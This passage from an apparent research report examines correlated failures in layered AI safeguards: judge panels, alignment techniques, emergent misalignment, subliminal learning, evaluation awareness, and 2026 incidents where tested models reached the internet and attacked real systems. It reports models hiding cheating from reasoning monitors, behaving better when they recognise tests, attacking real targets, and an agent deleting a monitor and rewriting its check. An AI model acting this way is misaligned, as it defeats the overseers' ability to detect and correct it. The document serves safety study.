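Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and explained that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. A safeguard that shares a mistaken belief with the main model could likewise approve answers in which that mistake causes harm.

Researchers have since studied panels of judges that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

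k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

The nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation (phi) of 0.39, so their votes together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The 2.2 figure measures the information in the votes, so it differs from Yang's number of equivalent layers, which is calculated from joint failures.

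Hossain and colleagues applied the same formula to more recent models. Three judges from competing companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On 300 comparisons from an answer-safety dataset, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Among the six most capable judges in the study, errors were about as correlated for pairs from different companies (0.42) as for pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

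Most of these tasks only loosely resemble blocking misuse. Yang's is closer, since its judges decided whether to stop an agent's action. When Yang paired the DeepSeek judge with one from OpenAI or Anthropic, each pair was equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 independent layers. Pairs of Anthropic judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.32, so choosing the second judge from a different company added almost no independence.

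### How much of the agreement comes from difficulty

Another possible explanation for these results, based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, is that some questions are hard for every model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan tested this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), using data from the same two leaderboards. Garg also worked on the earlier study by Kim and colleagues.

They used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, then uses both to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. They then checked whether models got the same questions wrong more often than predicted. When they treated all questions as equally difficult, the models' errors were strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, the correlation shrank considerably and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

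A second experiment made this result harder to interpret. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. If every model in a dataset misses a question because of a shared defect, the calculation attributes the misses to the question's difficulty. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. They could not tell whether the HELM models are nearly independent or so similar that the calculation cannot detect the similarity.

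This may help to explain why researchers disagree so widely about the importance of difficulty.

| Study | How it measured difficulty | What difficulty explained |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Disagreement among human annotators | 7% to 14% of the accuracy lost to shared errors on the main dataset |
| Hossain and colleagues | Errors of less capable judges | Nothing on one dataset; on another, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.38 |
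| Yang | Misses by other layers | 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures of two judges |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | How readily the unprotected model complied | 71% of the association between safeguards other than the separate classifier |
| Jo and colleagues | Errors of all the models in the dataset | Much of the correlation, and all of it for some pairs |

Difficulty explained little about the shared errors when researchers measured it by what people or weaker models found hard, and more when they measured it by the errors of the systems under study or similar ones. The studies differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive. One explanation may be that many of the shared errors fell on questions that are hard for a particular kind of model but fairly easy for people.

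This dispute doesn't change the measured rate of joint failure, because a request that both layers miss gets through whatever the reason. But it does affect what a developer should do. If both classifiers inherited a gap from one dataset, retraining one of them on other data should help. If the request is hard for language models in general, a model from another company will probably miss it too. Zinner's results also suggest that knowing which company developed each model is little help in predicting which ones will fail together, since the groups of models that failed on the same questions bore almost no relation to who had developed them.

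### Safeguards of different kinds

A layer that works on a different principle may fail on different requests. The clearest evidence comes from Yang's comparison of language-model judges with 174 written rules, each of which searches the text of an action for a pattern. One judge missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions, but the rules caught all but seven of these (1.3% of the 560), about the number expected to get past both if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 29 of the actions (5.2%), nearly five times the number expected if their misses were independent.

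Yang does not claim that the rules and judges are independent, because there was too little data to show it. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Written rules are easy to inspect and take little compute to run, but they cover only what their authors thought of, and an attacker who knows them can evade them. Adding rules doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But when the rule layer was combined with any three of the judges, the new rules caught nothing more, because at least one of those judges had already caught each action the new rules covered.

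Text classifiers can recognise harmful meaning in wording that no rule anticipated. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on a small open model, the separate classifier was by far the strongest of the seven safeguards. Classifiers need more computing power than rules, and most of the shared causes of failure described above can affect them, including the base model and the policy.

A developer can gain some diversity by combining classifiers of different sizes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of their most capable judges and those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six capable ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was 91.5% accurate, which was still below the 93.3% achieved by a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok.

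However, changing the type of model doesn't guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include unstated conventions in the scoring task and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not separate them.

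Activation probes are classifiers that read the main model's activations. They add little computation, since the model produces the activations anyway, and they may pick up information that is not obvious in the text. But a probe depends on the model it reads, so if the model misinterprets a request, the probe may inherit the error. Developers must also check or retrain a probe whenever they change the model. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes ranked an ordinary harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time, yet it blocked none of the attack prompts optimised against it.

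Human reviewers can draw on knowledge that no model has and can investigate an account's history. But they are slow and expensive, they tire, and they usually work from the same policy as the classifiers. They also tend to see only what an automated layer sends them, so a request that no classifier flags never reaches them. Reviewing a random sample of all traffic would avoid this, but reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless conversations, and some customers do not allow their data to be kept for review.

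Referrals can also make an automated layer look better than it is. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The experiment included no human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of the 47 they would have stopped.

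## Whether different training methods fail for the same reasons

Developers can find shared causes of failure among classifiers by comparing their base models, data and policies. Shared weaknesses among the methods used to train the main model are harder to find, and few researchers have tried to measure them. Dung and Mai did a theoretical analysis of seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. They considered which of seven conditions might make each technique fail. They released the analysis as a preprint in October 2025, and the 2026 conference version has the same table of results.

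### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. Two are the standard methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, which reward a model based on ratings from people or an AI evaluator. The third is weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor labels examples for a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor at the task.

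Two other techniques are meant to help people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Developers then train a stronger system on the combined work and repeat the process.

In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern in a model's activations that accompanies a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but wouldn't pursue goals.

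Dung and Mai concentrate on failure modes that could affect many techniques:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique, which is often a loss of performance.
- Capability growth: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: a model develops a strong tendency early in training to appear aligned when it isn't.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate to undermine the check.
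- Emergent misalignment: further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging the result of a task is not much easier than doing the task.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in situations like those in its training but not in others.

In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition. The asterisks mark five entries that conflict with their text.

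| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
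| Representation engineering | No* | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes* |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

### Why the low-cost methods share weaknesses

The rows for AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are identical. Human feedback differs from them only on collusion, because its ratings come directly from people. A developer who combined the three methods would therefore still face five conditions that might defeat them all. For example, a model that had learned early to appear aligned might give good answers throughout training and behave differently after release, whether the feedback came from people, an AI evaluator or a weaker model.

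Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the training process the three methods share, in which later training mainly brings out and directs abilities the model gained in pretraining. The methods are cheap because they keep this process and change little more than the source of the feedback. Keeping it also exposes all three to harmful tendencies that arise in pretraining and to the poorly understood ways in which models generalise from later training. All three also depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

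Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid several of these conditions by changing how the model is trained. Developers would train a Scientist AI from scratch without giving it goals, and would use iterated amplification to teach abilities step by step under human direction. Both are expensive. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained by iterated amplification, since a person has to divide up every task. They also expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. A company afraid of falling behind its competitors will therefore tend to choose the methods that share weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects would be better placed to pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification.

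### Debate and representation engineering

Debate and representation engineering overlap much less in how they fail. In a debate, each system has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and honest strategies have been mathematically proven to succeed under some idealised conditions. Dung and Mai therefore count debate as resistant to early deception. But the judge must be able to follow the argument, and Dung and Mai doubt that people could follow it at every level of AI capability. The two debaters might also collude.

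Representation engineering doesn't need a judge or a second system, so it avoids the problems that come with relying on one. Its main weakness is that developers apply it after the model has acquired its abilities. If the model is already deceptive by then, it may be able to mislead the people examining its activations.

According to the table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that defeats both techniques. Dung and Mai see this as a large opportunity and call for more research on fitting debate into ordinary training, with representation engineering as an additional layer. It isn't clear that the two can be combined, because debate assumes that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas representation engineering modifies a model that already has its abilities. Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model.

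### How far the table can be trusted

The entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries have more evidence behind them than others. The entry on emergent misalignment for human feedback is based on experiments with models trained using human feedback. It isn't publicly known whether developers also used AI feedback on those models, so Dung and Mai infer that AI feedback has the same weakness because the two methods are similar.

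The conflicts between the table and the text affect the recommendations. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to early deception or collusion, but according to the text, the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest.

The table and the discussion of representation engineering both list dangerous generalisation as a failure mode, because training on a model's internal representations might teach it to deceive more effectively. A later passage omits it. If that passage is right, debate and representation engineering share no failure mode. Otherwise they share dangerous generalisation, which affects six of the seven techniques. There are smaller conflicts over the cost of representation engineering, which is low in one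 passage and moderate in another, and over Scientist AI, where the text treats capability growth as a definite failure mode.

Counting failure modes can also exaggerate the differences between techniques. Human feedback is vulnerable to capability growth because people can't assess work far beyond their own skill. It is vulnerable to tasks that are hard to evaluate for nearly the same reason, but the table counts the two as separate weaknesses.

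Two techniques that share a failure mode can have weakly or strongly correlated failures. Suppose both fail only under one shared condition, which arises 10% of the time. If each independently has a 20% chance of failing under that condition, both fail 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% of the time, and phi, the correlation between their failures, is about 0.18. If each has a 90% chance instead, both fail 8.1% of the time and phi is about 0.89. The table would have the same entries for both pairs of techniques.

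Techniques with no failure mode in common can still fail together if the conditions that cause each to fail tend to arise at the same time. For example, a sudden jump in capability could leave the judge of a debate unable to follow it, and could also produce a model deceptive enough to defeat representation engineering.

### The objection from an intelligent adversary

Defence in depth comes from fields such as nuclear engineering, where the hazards don't plan. One objection to applying it to advanced AI is that an intelligent adversary can make defences with unrelated weaknesses fail at the same time. If so, it matters little whether those defences tend to fail together under ordinary conditions. An outside attacker can do this by choosing inputs, and a capable misaligned model might do it from within, for instance by behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

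Dung and Mai do consider an intelligent adversary. In both early deception and collusion, AI systems work against the technique, and by their analysis techniques differ in how well they withstand these conditions. Overlap still matters against such an adversary, because one strategy may defeat every technique that shares a weakness. If the techniques have different weaknesses, the adversary needs a strategy for each and must carry them all out without being caught by any of the techniques.

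This reply is strongest when the adversary has limited ability. It gives little reason to think that techniques with different weaknesses would stop a system far more capable than its supervisors, and Dung and Mai don't estimate how capable such a system would have to be. Their table therefore gives better grounds for distrusting a combination of techniques whose weaknesses overlap than for relying on one whose weaknesses don't.

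### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have tested some of the causes of failure that can pass through training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks. Each task was answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation. As expected, the trained model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

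The trained model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o rated 20% of the trained model's answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate for the more capable GPT-4.1 was about 50% after the same kind of training.

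Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to narrow down the cause. Models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or when trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. The researchers hypothesize that the intent suggested by the training examples matters more than the code itself.

The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who measured only refusals could conclude that safety training had survived even though the model had become dangerous in other ways. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Tests without the trigger would miss the problem, no matter how many were run.

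The most relevant experiment for Dung and Mai's analysis used a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had received no safety training. The model answered every question with code, so the researchers placed their questions inside a programming task. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike the same model trained on secure code. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on a particular method of safety training, so a developer is less likely to avoid it by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. Safety training may still reduce it, since another group found stronger misalignment in models trained only to be helpful.

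Researchers have found the effect in several model families and with several training methods, but its size is less certain. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 20% on the eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

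The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute, but several results suggest that it lies partly in what models learn before the narrow training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations before that training predicted its later alignment scores on particular questions. Experiments have also altered the persona subspace, a set of directions in a model's activations that represent the kind of character it is portraying. In one Qwen model, removing these directions throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, with no narrow training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

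These results support Dung and Mai's view that representation engineering could protect against emergent misalignment. Repairing a model afterwards seems harder. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. They then adjusted its activations towards honesty. Two versions of the method restored the model's score on an honesty test but reduced the misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%. The experiments used different models and different directions, so they don't show how much of the difference in results comes from timing. But they suggest that a "no" in the table may not apply to every form of a technique.

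### Subliminal learning

Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data that seems harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not a correctly formatted sequence, then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

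Cloud and colleagues then used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They filtered out 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining number sequences gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded every wrong answer and everything an AI judge flagged as suspicious, which together made up 56% of the teacher's output. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

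Filtering by content failed because the signal doesn't seem to lie in the meaning of the data. Human inspection and an AI judge could not reliably identify the trait in the filtered data. GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up the preference when it received the same data as examples in a prompt, so a classifier built on the same model might also miss it.

In these experiments, the trait passed reliably only when teacher and student had the same base model. The one exception was a pair with different names, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the pattern. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and training moves the teacher by a small step Δ. The student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. If the training minimises squared error, the student's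 step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where J describes how the outputs on those inputs change with the parameters. The overlap between the two steps is then proportional to

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

Unless this is exactly zero, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. The argument doesn't apply if the models start from different parameters. The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't determine how much a student's behaviour will change over a full training run.

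Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) question how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by keeping a model's parameters fixed and training a small added component. In their tests on openly available models, the effect was strongest when this component was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the evaluation used the same system instruction as the training. Without the instruction, the rate was only 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

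These findings suggest the risk is limited, but they aren't conclusive. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's training service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't publish. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight of its new tasks, although its experiments also used LoRA. The effect also extends beyond preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions.

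For layered protection, the most important condition is the shared base model. If this kind of transmission always required one, a developer could prevent it between two layers by building them on different models, but later experiments found exceptions. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two students on one million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with compatible tokenizers, the components that split text into units. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer between different models is weaker because the traits correspond to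 directions in a model's activations, and parts of those directions are specific to each model.

Using a different base model therefore seems to weaken the transmission but not reliably prevent it. If developers use one model to generate training data for both a new model and the classifier that protects it, a hidden defect in the first model could reach both, and inspecting the data might not reveal it. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also consider where models and their training data came from.

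Defects may also spread through AI feedback. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes a test in which one copy of a Qwen model acts as the judge and another copy learns from its preferences. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass through a judge's scores. An evaluator could therefore pass a defect to the model it is training without the collusion that Dung and Mai describe.

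Changing the base model may not prevent failures caused by preference data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected examples from an existing preference dataset so that training on them would produce flattery or misalignment. The examples looked unrelated to these traits, but training on them increased the traits in every student model tested. Because the researchers chose the examples for this purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary preference data has the same effect.

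## How evaluations can fail together

Testing should reveal a defect that survives training, and developers rarely rely on one test. Before a release they may measure dangerous abilities, count refusals of harmful requests, watch the model work as an agent and invite outsiders to attack it. These evaluations are layers against a particular danger if each could reveal it, because the danger then reaches the public only if all of them miss it. A test of hacking ability does not back up a test of biological knowledge, so a long list of evaluations may include only two or three that could catch a given problem.

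Suppose five tests could each reveal a model's tendency to deceive its users, and each misses it 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss it about 0.03% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that the model recognises all five as tests and behaves well in them, the probability that all five miss the tendency rises to just over 10%, more than 300 times as high. A sixth test of the same sort would hardly lower it. The developer would also see five good results that seem to strongly confirm one another.

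### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Clues can include an invented company, unusually tidy files or a prompt that resembles a published test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose when the test measures dangerous abilities. Tests written by one team tend to contain the same clues, so a model that recognises one may recognise the rest.

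In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measured how often models covertly pursued goals their developers did not intend. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, special training cut the rate from around 13% to 0.4% in models such as o3 and o4-mini. But the models frequently wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the test.

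The size of the error depends on how often a model recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes for real and 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 80% of test situations, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

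A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026, several Claude models attacked real organisations during tests that their prompts described as simulations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To find out how much this belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

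Anthropic also gave separate copies of the model the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies were much more likely to detect signs of a real system. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have discounted evidence it could interpret. When researchers questioned it afterwards, it acknowledged possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

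Evaluation awareness is hard to measure by counting how often a model writes that it is in a test, because such a statement may be a correct inference, a mistake, or an excuse for something the model would have done anyway.

Anthropic then recreated the scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true this time. The experiment can't show whether they would also mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 had, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies outside the test.

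### Shared graders and familiar test material

Large evaluations produce more answers than people can read, so developers often have a language model grade them. If one model grades several tests, a flaw in its judgement can distort all the results. A grader that treats a confident explanation as proof of good intentions might pass a dangerous model on tests of honesty, refusals and behaviour as an agent. The risk is probably greater when the grader resembles the model under test, since the language models used as judges in Goel and colleagues' experiments favoured models similar to themselves.

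Anthropic relied on its own model in this way when it looked for further incidents. An AI agent carried out the first search, over roughly 141,000 test records, and missed a set of records in which Claude had had internet access. Anthropic found these records in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and discovered a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

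Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but weaker evidence that it would find unfamiliar kinds of incident. Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, so it might have accepted the same poor reasoning they had. The first scan depended less on judgement because it looked for addresses, but Claude then made the decision about each record, so the scan could not correct Claude's mistakes.

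Several evaluations can also be wrong because the model has seen their material in training. Developers collect training text from the public web, where researchers publish many tests along with the answers. The model may then learn the right responses to the tests without learning to behave well in other situations.

The direction of the error depends on what the test measures. Familiar questions in a test of dangerous abilities make a model look more capable than it is, so the developer may add more protection than it needs. In a test of safe behaviour, they make the model look safer than it is. If two tests of safe behaviour take questions from the same public collection, both may overstate the model's safety, and their agreement adds little evidence that the model is safe.

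Developers can reduce this problem by holding some tests out of training. Anthropic built such a test for biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify an action. It found the lowest rates in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. It also found that training on more exercises in safe behaviour lowered the rate on the held-out test, which is better evidence than improvement on the exercises themselves would be.

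A held-out test can lose its value if material about it later enters training data. Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can study it. Any developer that trains on web text would now have to filter out that record, and discussions of it, before using the same scenario as a test.

### Written reasoning as shared evidence

Developers read a model's written reasoning to interpret test results, to monitor the model while it works and to investigate incidents. If the reasoning misrepresents what drives the model's actions, all three can fail together.

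In a 2025 study described by The Decoder, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor the written reasoning of a more advanced model during training. The advanced model often wrote openly that it planned to cheat on its tasks, which GPT-4o could detect. When the researchers penalised the model for writing this, it quickly learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. A developer that trains a model to produce more acceptable reasoning may therefore weaken every test that depends on reading it.

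Anthropic's investigators had a different problem with Mythos 5. The company's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), relied heavily on what Claude had written to conclude that Claude had mistaken real systems for parts of an exercise. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

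The reasoning that misled the investigators also misled automated monitors. Anthropic tested whether various safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. New monitors that read the model's reasoning caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted its claim that the environment was simulated and nobody would be harmed. The cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check an agent's actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked two.

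Hindsight may make these results look better than they are, as with OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-in. The miss is more informative because it happened despite the benefit of hindsight. It gives developers a reason to include some checks that don't rely on the model's explanation of itself. Examining activations is one possibility, but so far it has provided only weak evidence, such as Anthropic's analyses suggesting that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state.

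### The test environments built by Irregular

Evaluations can also share the computers and networks they run on. The company Irregular builds simulated networks in which AI developers test their models' hacking skills. In 2026, developers learned that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had reached the real internet during tests with Irregular and broken into outside systems.

The tests at Anthropic and OpenAI were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. As is usual in such tests, the developers had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability. Network isolation was therefore close to a single point of failure, because without it little except the model's own judgement could prevent an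 attack. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, so Claude received both a working connection and a false instruction. The instruction weakened the model's judgement because, if Claude believed it, Claude had a reason to treat any system it could reach as part of the exercise.

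That does not fully explain the attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns Anthropic later started from earlier points in the record.

| Developer | What its models reached | How the developer found out | Public disclosure |
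|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside systems in four incidents, one of them in January 2026 | Its own reviews found three on 24 July and the fourth in August | 30 July for the first three |
| OpenAI | A website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | An outside company's service | Irregular told it in late July | By the end of August |
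| Google | Three companies' systems, in May | Irregular told it in late July | September |

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The OpenAI entries come from an OpenAI statement (2026). The Meta and Google entries come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that Google confirmed its incidents.

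Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. The company's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real domain, and some models attacked the real site. This fits OpenAI's incident and the one involving Opus 4.7. But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. A matching name can't explain the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, or the one in which the research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

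The open connection is therefore a better candidate for the shared cause. Anthropic reports it for all four of its incidents, each in a test built by the same partner, and OpenAI reports it too. Meta also blamed a misconfigured test environment, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. For Google, the evidence is Irregular's confirmation that all four companies' breaches belong to the same issue. The Record also reports that security experts criticized Irregular's account for leaving key questions unanswered, and notes that the account does not give the total number of incidents.

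The tests made the breaches hard to notice, and some went undetected for months. According to Irregular, the breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security tools look for signs of hacking, but nearly everything the models were supposed to do in these tests looked like hacking.

An incident in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a different cause. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could download tools, as a real attacker would. The instructions identified the networks that the models could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute found 19 unauthorised events, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms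 that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing. Security monitoring worked as a second layer because it checked for something other than hacking. It detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour.

The companies have since changed their procedures. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded human review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor reported that Irregular has also cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers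 agree on internet access, monitoring and stop conditions.

Anthropic had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Its earlier tests could therefore all miss how a model would behave in that situation, however many the company ran. The company has added such an exercise but expects that other gaps remain.

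### Failures within one company and across the industry

OpenAI's September incident was a failure within one company, and monitoring quickly flagged the breach of network isolation. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. Its monitoring had not given all of these cases the expected severity. In some, the company had assumed that an agent hadn't reached the outside service because it hadn't obtained the information it was seeking.

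Despite the early alert, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the September run. It has since added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent such access on its own. According to Arab 48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's report, an OpenAI agent removed a monitor from code it was editing in October 2026 and rewrote the test meant to confirm that the monitor was there, but did not disable the monitoring of its own actions.

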